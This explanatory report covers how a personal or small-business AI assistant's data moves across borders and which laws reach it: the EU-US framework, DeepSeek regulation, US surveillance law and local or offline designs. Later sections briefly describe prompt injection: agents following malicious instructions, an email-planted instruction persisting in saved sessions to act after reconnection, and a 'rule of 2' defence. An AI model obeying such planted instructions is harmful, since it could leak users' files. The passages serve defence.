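Max Noll gives the fullest legal argument for the critics in *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). In a 2010 case against Germany, the Court of Justice required data protection authorities to be independent of government even when they supervise only private companies. Because a third country must offer essentially equivalent protection, Noll treats independence as a precondition for an adequacy decision. An official whom the president can dismiss for any reason is not independent, even if the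 president gives no direct orders.

Officials on both sides think the framework is sound. Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the US Department of Commerce, told a conference in November that he saw no practical effect from the judgment, because the FTC still has the power and duty to enforce companies' promises. He added that few complaints reach the FTC. A person complains first to the company, then to an independent dispute body, and can go to binding arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission was nearly as confident, though she described the matter as under "ongoing assessment". She thought the judgment mainly affects the commercial side of the framework, or how companies treat data, rather than government access.

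BBB National Programs' *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken* (2026) argues that a new review could strengthen the evidence for the framework. A review could do this if the Commission found a convincing substitute for the protection commissioners have lost.

The critics have the better argument about independence. Greenstein's answer is about the FTC's powers, but an agency can keep all its powers while its members hesitate to use them against a company the president favours. The officials are more convincing when they say that other transfer routes would survive.

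Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) develop that second point in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. The Supreme Court ruled on limits that Congress places on the president. An executive order and a regulation protect the judges of the Data Protection Review Court from dismissal, and these are limits the executive has placed on itself. Earlier Supreme Court rulings, which *Slaughter* left intact, hold that such a regulation binds the executive while it remains in force. The majority also declined to decide whether adjudicators can be protected from dismissal.

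According to noyb, this protection is too weak because the president can change the executive order at any moment. Christakis and colleagues reply that repealing the regulation would require a public procedure, and that the adequacy decision depends on the regulation staying in place. Noll suggests repairing the FTC's position the same way, with an order in which the president limits his own power to remove commissioners, but he doubts this will happen. Trump has already removed Democratic members of intelligence oversight bodies, and they say this violated the executive order that was meant to bind him.

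The pending appeal may not settle any of this. Latombe filed it eight months before *Slaughter*, and none of its four grounds concerns the FTC. The question would more naturally reach the Court through a new case. noyb had said it would file one within weeks if Brussels did not act, according to PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt* (2026). Duball reports that Schrems said in August his lawyers were drafting the case, but that they had not filed it by 19 November. The Commission could also suspend or repeal the framework, but that is unlikely in the current political climate, according to Wilson Sonsini's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026).

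### What users would notice if the framework fell

Ana's assistant would probably keep working as before. If she sends her prompts directly to a US company, that disclosure still isn't a transfer, so she doesn't need the framework. Her provider might need it for its own transfers to a US cloud company. If she deals with an Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary would have to find another legal way to send her data to its parent. Either way, she might only get an email about an updated privacy policy.

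The bookkeeper would have more to do. If her provider's contract already includes standard contractual clauses as a fallback, she would have to check that they have taken effect and review her transfer assessment. If the contract relies only on the framework, she would have to stop sending client files until the provider offered another transfer mechanism. She should not count on a grace period, since the Court of Justice gave none when it struck down Privacy Shield. Wilson Sonsini suggests that companies put the clauses in place now, alongside the framework.

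If the framework fell, the effect on the clauses would depend on the reason. Christakis and colleagues argue that a judgment based only on the FTC's lack of independence would leave the clauses intact, because the importer's duties come from the contract and a European regulator supervises the exporter. Wilson Sonsini is more cautious, because many companies have assumed in their transfer assessments that the FTC is independent.

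A judgment against the safeguards on government access would be much more serious because it would also undermine transfers under the clauses. Meta kept sending European data to the United States under the clauses after *Schrems II*, and Ireland's regulator fined it €1.2 billion for doing so in 2023. After a judgment against the safeguards, some providers might restrict their European service or move processing to the EU, and a bookkeeper might have to change provider.

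### China, South Korea and India

Consent has a larger role in Chinese transfer law than in the GDPR. Under Article 39 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, a company that sends personal data abroad must tell people the recipient's name and contact details, what data it will send, why and how the recipient will process it, and how they can exercise their rights against the recipient. It must also get their "separate consent", so having them accept general terms of use is not enough.

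In a 2023 case about the French hotel group Accor, the Guangzhou Internet Court accepted that sending a guest's details abroad to complete a booking did not need this consent, but that sending them for marketing did.

In China, a company that sends personal data abroad needs a government security assessment, a filed standard contract or a certification, even with consent. Which one it needs depends on how much data it sends and how sensitive the data is. Rules from 2024 exempt most companies from this requirement if they send ordinary data about fewer than 100,000 people in a year. The exemption does not cover sensitive data, such as health data, even if it concerns only one person. Like the GDPR, the Chinese law does not cover an individual's handling of data for personal or family affairs, so these duties would apply to a bookkeeper in Shanghai but not to a private user there.

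South Korea used to depend heavily on consent for overseas transfers, but since 2023 separate consent has been one of several grounds. A company can also send data abroad for processing or storage that its contract with the person requires, if it describes the transfer in its privacy policy or notifies the person. Other grounds cover recipients with an approved certification and countries whose protection the Korean regulator recognises as equivalent, as it did for the EU in September 2025. The regulator can also order a company to stop a transfer.

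India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, by contrast, allows transfers to any country unless the government restricts that country by notification. The company needs a legal ground for processing the data, but not separate consent to send it abroad. The government can set conditions on making the data available to foreign states and require the most significant companies to keep certain data in India. Like the Act's consent rules, these provisions take effect in May 2027.

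| | Starting point | Role of consent in a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Prohibited without an adequacy decision, safeguards or an exception | Explicit consent, as an exception |
| China | Allowed after notice and, above certain thresholds, an official procedure | Separate consent, with some exceptions |
| South Korea | Prohibited without one of the listed grounds | Separate consent, as one ground among several |
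| India | Allowed unless the government restricts the country | No separate consent |

For the maker of an assistant, a consent screen designed for China could therefore be unnecessary in India and insufficient in the EU.

### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

In January 2025, the Chinese provider DeepSeek released a chatbot app that became popular worldwide within weeks. Its cloud service stored users' data in China. Regulators in three countries intervened, with different results.

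Italy's data protection authority acted first, asking DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had by then disappeared from the Italian app stores. Five months later, TechRadar's *Deepseek faces ban in Germany as privacy watchdog reports the app* (2025) still described the app as banned in Italy.

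DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea, where it suspended new downloads in February 2025 on the regulator's recommendation. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent or any mention in its privacy policy. The data included the text of prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The regulator told DeepSeek to delete those prompts and establish a legal basis for its transfers. DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy, and new downloads resumed at the end of April.

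In Germany, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) rejected the argument that DeepSeek had used in Italy. The Commissioner found that Article 3(2) applied even though DeepSeek had no EU office, because it offered its app in the German app stores with a German description and people could use it in German.

On 6 May 2025, the commissioner, Meike Kamp, gave DeepSeek the choice of withdrawing the app from the German stores, stopping the transfers to China, or meeting the legal conditions for them. China has no adequacy decision, and DeepSeek could not convince Kamp that other safeguards gave Germans equivalent protection. She cited Chinese authorities' extensive rights of access to company data and the lack of enforceable remedies.

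Kamp found that DeepSeek broke Article 46(1), which requires safeguards for a transfer. Her finding is mostly consistent with the EDPB's guidelines, because the press release states that DeepSeek passed German users' data on to Chinese processors, which the EDPB counts as a transfer. The guidelines don't count the earlier step, in which users gave their data to DeepSeek themselves, as Maria did when she ordered her dress. If DeepSeek had kept everything on its own servers, Kamp would have needed another basis, such as the duty to keep data secure.

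DeepSeek did not comply. Kamp could have fined the company but chose not to because she could not have collected the money in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025). Instead, on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act required both companies to review her notice promptly but left them to decide whether to block the app. Little has been published about their decisions, but Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (September 2025) reports that Google refused.

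Regulators have a more realistic chance of fining a company that has an EU office, so one is worth looking for when choosing a provider. In May 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely. TikTok, whose European headquarters are in Dublin, appealed.

Removing an app from a store would also have little effect on a locally run assistant, because Ana could paste a DeepSeek API key into its settings without using an app store. If she selected a DeepSeek model through a router instead, her emails might go to a host in the United States or Europe and never reach China, because DeepSeek publishes its model weights and other companies run them. To find out which country receives her data, she has to check the host as well as the model's name.

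## Where data is stored and which governments and courts can demand it

Suppose Ana picks a US company that runs DeepSeek's model on servers in Frankfurt. Her emails may stay in Germany, but a US court could still order the company to hand them over.

Data residency is the country in which a company stores or processes data. Legal reach is the power of a country's authorities to make someone produce that data, and it depends mainly on whom they can punish for refusing. A court that can fine a company at home can often make it hand over data it keeps abroad. Storing Ana's emails in Frankfurt therefore lets Germany demand them, since German police can search a data centre there whoever owns it, but it doesn't stop the United States from demanding them too.

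### The CLOUD Act

In 2013, US investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not reach data held abroad, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. In 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider of communications or remote computing services to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

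Possession and custody cover data on the company's own machines, including data it holds for customers. Control is wider. US courts generally ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the data, and some also treat the practical ability to get it as control. If staff at a US parent company can log in and retrieve its Irish subsidiary's records, the parent probably controls them.

The Act can also cover non-American companies with American customers, according to *Rapport n° 199*, a French Senate report on public cloud contracts (Richard, 2025). A small French host with no business in the United States is much harder for a US court to reach.

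Under the Act, US agencies still need a warrant to get the content of messages, and a judge must first find probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. A prosecutor could not use such a warrant to collect every prompt sent from Madrid. A provider can also ask the court to weigh the conflict with foreign law before enforcing the order.

A provider can only hand over data it has. When Signal, the encrypted messaging service, received a US grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A hosted model needs readable text, so the nearest equivalent for Ana is a provider that deletes the prompt as soon as it has answered.

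European authorities have similar powers. Under the EU's e-evidence regulation, which began to apply in August 2026, a court in one member state can order a provider that serves EU customers to produce data wherever it is stored. A court in Lyon could therefore demand Ana's prompts even if they were stored on a server in Virginia.

### Microsoft France's testimony

Two Microsoft France executives testified under oath on 10 June 2025 to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. According to PPC Land, Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector, said that since January 2025 Microsoft had guaranteed by contract that European customers' data does not leave the EU, whether it is stored, in transit or being processed.

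A senator asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without the French government's agreement. *Microsoft exec admits it 'cannot guarantee' data sovereignty* (Kunert, 2025) quotes his reply: "No, I cannot guarantee that, but, again, it has never happened before." Carniaux also accepted that Microsoft would have to comply with a properly framed request. According to heise's *Not sovereign*, he said Microsoft could refuse only requests that were formally unfounded.

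The two executives' statements are consistent, because Microsoft can promise its customers where it will run their software, but its contract with them does not bind a US judge.

Microsoft declined to comment to Kunert, but Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, testified in May 2026 at a National Assembly inquiry chaired by Philippe Latombe, the member of parliament who is challenging the EU–US framework. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), she said the company had never given foreign authorities data from a European public body. For private companies, she knew of one case in three years. She said Microsoft contests requests in court and cannot supply readable data when only the customer holds the encryption keys.

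De Bilbao did not answer yes or no when asked whether Microsoft is legally required to hand over data once a judge has approved the request and no appeal remains. She offered a written answer instead. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, took the lack of an answer as a yes, which matches what Carniaux had told the Senate.

Microsoft's figures are good evidence that US authorities rarely obtain European organisations' data from the company. They are much weaker evidence about private individuals, because de Bilbao's figures covered public bodies and companies.

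### Section 702 surveillance

The CLOUD Act concerns criminal investigations. For foreign intelligence, US agencies have relied on section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It lets them target people they reasonably believe to be outside the United States and who are not "US persons" (roughly, citizens and permanent residents). The agencies can then direct US providers to supply the targets' communications. A special court approves the agencies' procedures for up to a year at a time, but does not approve each target.

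Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. It allows agencies to target people like Ana, but only if they expect to get foreign intelligence from their communications. Agencies are more likely to collect her messages because they are targeting someone she writes to than because they are targeting her. The law's definition of a provider includes remote computing services, so it probably covers companies that run hosted models.

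Public figures don't show how often this happens at a particular company. Google's representative told the French hearing in May that US law prevents the company from giving details, so its transparency report contains only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

How much server location matters is less clear under section 702 than under the CLOUD Act. Richard reads the section as covering a US provider's servers abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes it as surveillance, carried out inside the United States, of people who are abroad. Outside the country, US agencies can also collect data under Executive Order 12333, which permits bulk collection and does not involve the special court. Data on a server in Frankfurt could therefore fall outside section 702 but still be collected under the order.

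Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues because the transition rules let existing authorisations run until their own expiry dates. The special court reportedly approved a one-year authorisation in March, and the Brennan Center, a US legal institute, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Providers must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse.

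*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress takes office. Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups oppose renewal without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement. As of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether the annual defence bill would include a renewal.

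The warrant proposal would not help Ana, because it covers only searches for Americans' communications. She would gain more if the law were not revived, because after March the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Few private individuals in Madrid would meet that test. Two Republican committee chairs have already asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

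### Article 48 of the GDPR

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court judgment or administrative decision that requires a company to disclose personal data can be recognised or enforced in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. These treaties let one country's authorities ask another's for evidence.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain what a company in the EU should do when a foreign authority asks it for personal data. The company needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases to disclose the data, and the request itself is not one. It also needs a valid ground for transferring the data abroad. If a treaty provides only for cooperation between authorities, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to the national authority. It cannot use its contract with the customer as its legal basis,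 and can rely on legitimate interests only in exceptional circumstances. It also may not collect and store data just in case the police ask for it.

How much this helps depends on who receives the order:

- If a US agency writes directly to a provider's Irish subsidiary, Article 48 applies.
- If the agency orders the US parent to produce the data and the parent asks the subsidiary for it, Article 48 does not apply. The subsidiary's disclosure to its parent is still a transfer, so it must meet the GDPR's other conditions.
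- If Ana sent her prompts straight to a US company, the agency can order that company to produce them without involving anyone in the EU. Article 48 gives her no protection.

Article 48 of the GDPR leaves a large gap when a US agency addresses its order to the American parent company, which is usually easier than addressing the European subsidiary. The article prevents European courts from enforcing the order, but an American court can still punish the parent for disobeying it. The parent may therefore have to choose between contempt of court in the United States and a GDPR fine for its group in Europe.

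Secrecy orders can cause a similar conflict. If the bookkeeper's processor in the EU receives a foreign request for her clients' files, it must tell her without undue delay unless EU or national law forbids this, and a US secrecy order does not count as such a law. Yet Carniaux testified that Microsoft must ask the US authorities for permission before informing a customer.

### European residency offers

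A data residency offer can cover where the provider stores prompts, where it runs the model (called inference), where it keeps logs, and which staff can see data when they fix a fault. Providers often promise only some of these.

When OpenAI introduced European data residency in February 2025, it offered to store new ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers' content in Europe, but left open where the model would run. For eligible API customers, it offered to process requests in Europe without storing the prompts or replies. The API offer is much better for confidential files because it leaves little for anyone to demand later.

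Lagarde told the Senate that Microsoft's EU Data Boundary covers storage, processing, application logs and support data. It does not cover Anthropic's models in Copilot.

Amazon launched its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. Its representative told the National Assembly that the service includes AI services, is physically and operationally separate from Amazon's other data centres, and has only European staff handling support and access to the buildings. Amazon also says its server design prevents its staff from reading customers' data. Amazon still owns the service, so a US court could ask whether the American parent controls the data stored there.

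| Offer | Storage | Inference | Logs and support | Intended customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, 2025 offer | Prompts and replies not stored | Europe | Account and usage records may leave Europe | Eligible API customers |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, 2025 offer | Europe | No promise at launch | No promise at launch | Organisations |
| Microsoft EU Data Boundary | EU and EFTA | EU and EFTA, except some models | Included, according to Microsoft | Organisations |
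| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | EU | EU | European staff | Mainly organisations |

None of these offers suits a private user with one API key. Anthropic's API did not suit such a user in February 2026 either, because its new setting let customers keep inference in the United States but not in Europe.

Ana's most practical option is a provider that uses European servers by default, such as Mistral, which sells to individuals. Mistral is also a French company, so a US agency would have less direct power over it. But she has to connect to Mistral directly, because Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to its models, and a prompt sent through either goes to an American host.

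To earn France's SecNumCloud certificate, a cloud service must meet rules on where data is stored and show that it is protected from non-European laws. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, earned it in December 2025 with a service built on Google's technology. Google has a non-voting observer on the S3NS board. According to Richard, certified services cost about 25% to 40% more than the same provider's uncertified ones. The S3NS certificate covers infrastructure that an organisation could run a model on, but not ready-made online software, so Ana could not get this protection with an ordinary chatbot subscription.

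### The order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations

Courts can also order companies to keep user data during private lawsuits. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

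The order covered chats that users had deleted, temporary chats and API logs that would normally have expired after 30 days. It applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API accounts. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not store prompts and replies.

Using their own API key therefore did not protect users unless they also had one of these agreements. The software developer Simon Willison thought paying API customers might move to competitors whose data retention promises had not been overridden by a court order.

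Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September. According to an October update to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the Times was still demanding a set of data from April to September 2025. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

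Suppose Ana had sent the doctor's email through OpenAI's API on 20 May 2025. OpenAI would normally have deleted it after 30 days, by 19 June. Under the order, it had to keep the email for at least 129 days, until 26 September, even though Ana would not have been a party to the case. Her address in Madrid would have helped her only when the order ended, since a user in Boston could have waited much longer for deletion.

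A separate order, beyond the one to preserve logs, required OpenAI to give the Times 20 million ChatGPT conversations, randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that this order did not affect API or business customers. OpenAI's Dane Stuckey wrote that the company was removing identifying details from the sample. Stein upheld the disclosure order too, in January 2026. An API customer's logs could thus have been preserved but exempt from disclosure.

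A 30-day retention period in a provider's terms is therefore a promise about its normal practice. The terms usually allow longer retention where the law requires it, so OpenAI did not necessarily break its contract by obeying the court. The bookkeeper should not guarantee her clients that a provider will delete their files after 30 days, but she could say that it normally does so unless a legal duty or a safety investigation requires it to keep them. A zero-data-retention agreement would give her a firmer answer, but providers generally have to approve the customer first.

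### One Chinese model on three hosts

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, the numbers a computer needs to run them. Ana could use the same model through DeepSeek's own service, through a US host or, if she chose a small enough version, on her own machine.

| Where the model runs | Who receives the prompt | Whose authorities can demand it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek and its suppliers | China's |
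| A US host | The host and its suppliers | Those of the United States and of the country where the servers are |
| Ana's laptop | No outside company, if the assistant uses no online tools | Spain's |

On DeepSeek's own service, the main concern is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires citizens and companies to support and cooperate with the intelligence services, and Article 10 lets those services work inside and outside China. An earlier Senate inquiry, which Richard cites, concluded that the two articles together could lead Chinese companies to pass on foreigners' data. That conclusion is based on what the law permits and does not show that the Chinese government has read any particular user's prompts.

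If Ana uses a US host, DeepSeek receives none of her data, because the host runs its own copy of the weights. Chinese authorities would have no obvious way to compel an American host with no business in China to hand the data over. US authorities could demand it under the CLOUD Act, and under section 702 while its authorisation lasts. Using the US host's servers in Europe would not remove that exposure, but a European host with no American owner or business would greatly reduce it.

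If the model runs on Ana's laptop, a court can't order a model provider to hand over her chats, because no provider has them. Spanish police could still seize the laptop with a warrant, much as the FBI found Heppner's chats at his home. If she backs up her transcripts to an American cloud service that holds the encryption keys, US authorities could also demand the backup.

How the model behaves is a separate concern. If DeepSeek trained it to give slanted answers about Chinese politics, it could give them on all three hosts. Running the model on Ana's laptop protects her prompts but does not change its weights. A model that gives excellent answers can also run on a service with poor data practices.

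A model that controls an assistant can expose data even when it runs on the user's own machine. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, in its tests, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those using leading US models. An agent that followed such an instruction could email Ana's files to a stranger. She would need to restrict the assistant's tools to prevent that, wherever the model came from.

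### The US bulk-data rule

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted deals that give China, Russia and several other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The rule covers individuals as well as companies, so Americans might wonder whether they can still legally send prompts to DeepSeek.

The rule almost certainly does not affect ordinary personal use. It generally applies only above certain thresholds, counted over 12 months, and for health and financial data the threshold is more than 10,000 US persons. An American with a mailbox like Ana's might have health details about a few dozen people. The rule's ban on selling or licensing data also doesn't cover people who give a service their own information directly. Ana is outside the rule because she is neither American nor in the United States.

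A tool maker could reach the threshold without any one user sending much. Suppose a US company relays prompts to DeepSeek's service, and 12,000 American users mention their health over a year. If the company knew or should have known this, its contract with DeepSeek could be a restricted transaction. The company would then have to meet security requirements meant to keep DeepSeek from seeing identifiable data, which is very difficult when the model has to process the prompt.

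The same company could avoid the problem by running DeepSeek's weights on its own US servers, as long as nobody covered by the restrictions had access to the data. The rule restricts access to Americans' data and does not ban models for being made in China.

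## Offline and air-gapped designs

If Ana runs one of DeepSeek's smaller models on her own laptop, no model provider receives her 40 emails. Many duties in data protection law arise when one organisation passes data to another, so they don't apply if the emails and the model are on the same machine. Other duties apply to anyone who processes personal data for work, so the bookkeeper would have them even on a computer that had never been online.

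A local model runs on the user's own machine, which may still be online. Offline use means the machine is disconnected while the assistant works, but it can reconnect later. An air-gapped machine has no connection to any outside network, so people have to carry files to and from it. EFF suggests disconnecting from the internet as a test. This shows whether a feature can work offline, but not whether the program sends data once the connection returns.

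### Six designs

This table orders the designs by how much they expose to outside companies, from most to least. The duties are those of an organisation such as the bookkeeper's practice.

| Design | Who receives the text | Duties that disappear | Duties that remain | Duties that arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local assistant, hosted model | The model provider and its suppliers | None | Legal basis, security, records, access and deletion rights, supplier contracts, transfer rules | None |
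| Local redaction before sending | The same companies, with some details removed | Usually none | All of the above | Testing the redaction and protecting the list that reverses it |
| Hosted model in protected hardware | The company that runs the hardware, whose staff should be unable to read the text | Usually none | All of the above | Checking the proof of protection |
| Local model with network access | No model provider, but possibly search engines, plug-in makers and backup companies | Supplier contract and transfer rules for the model | Legal basis, security, records and rights, plus supplier duties for each online tool | Patching the model software and following the model's licence |
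| Offline use | Nobody while disconnected | Also those for online tools, while disconnected | Legal basis, security, records and rights | Checking what the machine sends when it reconnects |
| Air-gapped machine | Nobody, unless someone carries data out | Supplier contracts and transfer rules | Legal basis, security, records and rights | Updating by hand and controlling USB drives |

Whether redaction or protected hardware is safer depends on the task. If Ana wants the diagnosis in her summary, redaction can remove the doctor's name but not the diagnosis. For a ledger in which only the names are sensitive, redaction could be safer, because the names never leave the laptop.

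### The Spanish regulator on fully local agents

The AEPD's guide states that when an agent runs entirely locally, "there would be no further liability analysis". The sentence is in a section about identifying each party's role, where an organisation has to decide whether every outside service is a processor, a separate controller or neither. It means that without an outside service there is no other party to classify, not that local software is exempt.

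Wherever the software runs, the organisation is still the controller and has the duties set out in the same section of the guide. It must comply with the law, manage the new risks that the agent creates and consider whether the effects on people are proportionate.

The "entirely" condition is also hard to meet. If the bookkeeper rents a server and installs a model on it, she controls the software, but a hosting company stores the data. The EU regulators' 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors treat such a company as a processor even when the data is encrypted. An IT contractor who regularly sees client files while maintaining her laptop is probably a processor too.

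### What an organisation still owes

The GDPR covers automated processing whether or not the computer is connected to anything. A bookkeeper who decides for herself how to use her clients' records is a controller, and she remains one after moving all of them to an air-gapped computer.

She still needs a legal basis, though she may not need a new one. According to the AEPD, an agent that only does what an organisation was already doing, such as booking staff travel through the same services as before, needs no separate legal basis. If she also used old ledgers to predict which customers would pay late, that additional processing would need its own legal basis, and she would have to tell those customers beforehand.

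She also has to limit what the assistant reads. In the AEPD's example, an organisation wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. A local assistant makes downloading the whole list tempting because reading an extra thousand names is free and nobody outside notices.

Memory causes a similar problem. The AEPD describes a customer service agent that saves past complaints to give better answers later. The organisation has to ask whether it needs to keep former customers' personal details, and whether it may use them in every new case. The bookkeeper also has no provider to delete her prompts after 30 days when she works on her own machine. Transcripts stay on the disk until she removes them, unless the software has its own time limit.

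If a client's customer asks for a copy of their data, the bookkeeper must search the assistant's memory and transcripts as well as the ledgers. Deleting the customer from the ledger does not delete a note about them in a memory file. The AEPD expects organisations to choose systems that make such requests technically possible. The bookkeeper does not normally have to alter the model, because running a model does not change its weights. That would be different if she had trained it further on client files.

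The GDPR's rules on automated decisions also apply offline. A lender that let a model on an air-gapped machine reject loan applications without meaningful human involvement would have to meet the conditions in Article 22. The AEPD does not think every agent requires a formal impact assessment, but an organisation that already has one for the processing should review it before adding an agent.

When the bookkeeper works only on a client's instructions, and so is a processor, a local model saves her more paperwork because there is no sub-processor for the client to authorise.

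Ana has none of these duties for her own mail because of the household exemption, so moving the model to her laptop changes who can see her emails much more than it changes her legal duties. Marta probably gains the most, because no AI company receives her email. But if Ana's laptop leaks the email, Marta has no company to complain to, and the GDPR gives her no claim against Ana for purely household use.

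### Channels that send data out of a local setup

Running the model locally blocks only one of the ways data can leave the laptop. Suppose Ana repeats her request with a local model and also asks whether the medicine in the doctor's email is safe to combine with one she already takes. Several other programs and features could still send her data out.

| Channel | What can leave the laptop | If Ana switches it off |
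|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Her request and the summary | She has to type at the laptop |
| Web search | The names of the medicines and her IP address | The model answers from its training, which may be out of date |
| Plug-ins | Anything the plug-in can read | She loses the added features |
| Telemetry | Usage data and crash reports, which can contain fragments of text | The developer learns less about faults |
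| Updates | The program's version and her IP address | She has to install security fixes herself |
| Backup and synchronisation | Transcripts, memory files and saved emails | She could lose them along with the laptop |

Web search can reveal more about Ana than before. When the hosted model looked up the drug, the search came from Anthropic's servers. Now it comes from her laptop, so the search company can connect the two medicines with her IP address.

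Plug-ins are harder to check because each has its own developer and practices. EFF recommends looking through a program's settings for "Integrations", "Linked Apps" or "Add-ons" and revoking any that the user doesn't want. Some plug-ins are listed under MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI applications to other software.

A program that runs models locally may also offer hosted ones. Ollama, for example, added cloud models in 2025. If Ana picked one of those, her emails would go to a remote server even though she was using the same program.

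The AEPD recommends a "rule of 2" that helps to decide which channels to close first. An agent should not do all three of the following without human supervision:

- process content that strangers can influence
- access sensitive information
- take actions automatically

Ana's request already involves untrusted input, since anyone can send her an email, and private data, since her inbox contains health information. She therefore has to restrict the assistant's ability to change things or communicate externally. Disconnecting the laptop prevents the assistant from affecting anything outside it, though the assistant could still delete her files. If she stays online, she should approve each message or upload herself.

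Disconnecting the assistant may only delay a leak. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious instruction can remain in OpenClaw's saved sessions and influence its later actions. If one of the 40 emails contains such an instruction, the assistant might save it while offline on Monday and act on it after reconnecting on Tuesday. Ana can reduce this risk by deleting the session and checking the memory files before she goes back online.

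She downloads the emails, then turns off every channel. The assistant reads the emails from the disk and calls the model five times, as before. The same 80,000 tokens pass between programs on the laptop, and no new company receives them. Her email company still has the originals, so the doctor's message is no more private than it was before she asked for the summary.

An air-gapped computer would protect the summary better, but Ana would have to carry her mail to it on a USB drive. That makes sense for a fixed archive of sensitive documents, such as a lawyer's case file, but it is a poor way to keep up with daily email.

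### The licence of a downloaded model

Ana no longer has to accept a provider's terms of service, but she usually has to accept the model's licence. The licence lets her copy and use the weights without giving the publisher permission to use her emails, which the publisher never receives. Changes to the publisher's privacy policy don't affect the copy on her laptop.

Licences differ a great deal. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which is short, allows almost any use and disclaims all warranties. But R1 is far too large for a laptop, and DeepSeek built one of the smaller versions on Meta's Llama. Meta's licence conditions also apply to that version, so Ana can't tell from the name "DeepSeek" which licence she is accepting.

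Which models Ana can use may also depend on where she lives. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 do not grant people who live in the EU rights to the models that process images. In Madrid, she could therefore download the small text-only models, but not the 11-billion-parameter model that reads images. The restriction does not apply to end users of a product that includes the model, so she might be allowed to use it inside someone else's assistant.

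Some licences also restrict how people may use the model. Google's terms for Gemma 3 prohibit certain uses and let Google restrict use that violates the terms, "remotely or otherwise". Google would have no practical way to do so on an air-gapped machine, but a business using the model there could still breach the terms.

Downloading a model can also disclose some personal data. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, publishers can require users to share their contact information before they get access. This disclosure happens once and is small compared with sending the contents of a mailbox to a hosted model.

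### Patching and device security

When a model runs locally, the laptop's owner takes on the security work that a model provider's staff would do for hosted servers. In 2024 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let an attacker run code on the computer running it. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach Ollama, so the danger was greatest for people who had opened it to a network. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw, but each user had to install the new version.

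Updating is sensible but voluntary for Ana, while for the bookkeeper it is part of her duty to keep client data secure. If someone stole her laptop, she would have to assess whether to report the breach. With strong disk encryption she might not need to report it, because the thief probably could not read the files. Encryption is more important with a local assistant, because its transcripts and memory files collect information that used to be spread across many emails and folders.

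An air gap makes patching slower because someone has to download each update on another computer, check that it is genuine and carry it across. USB drives can also carry malware, which is probably how the Stuxnet worm reached computers at an Iranian nuclear site. The owner can accept slower patching because attackers cannot reach the machine over the internet, but should allow only drives that someone has checked for malware.

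### Cost and capability

A model's weights have to fit in the computer's memory. Developers often compress them to about 4 bits, or half a byte, for each parameter (the numbers that make up the model). A model with 30 billion parameters then needs about 15 GB:

30 billion × 0.5 bytes = 15 GB

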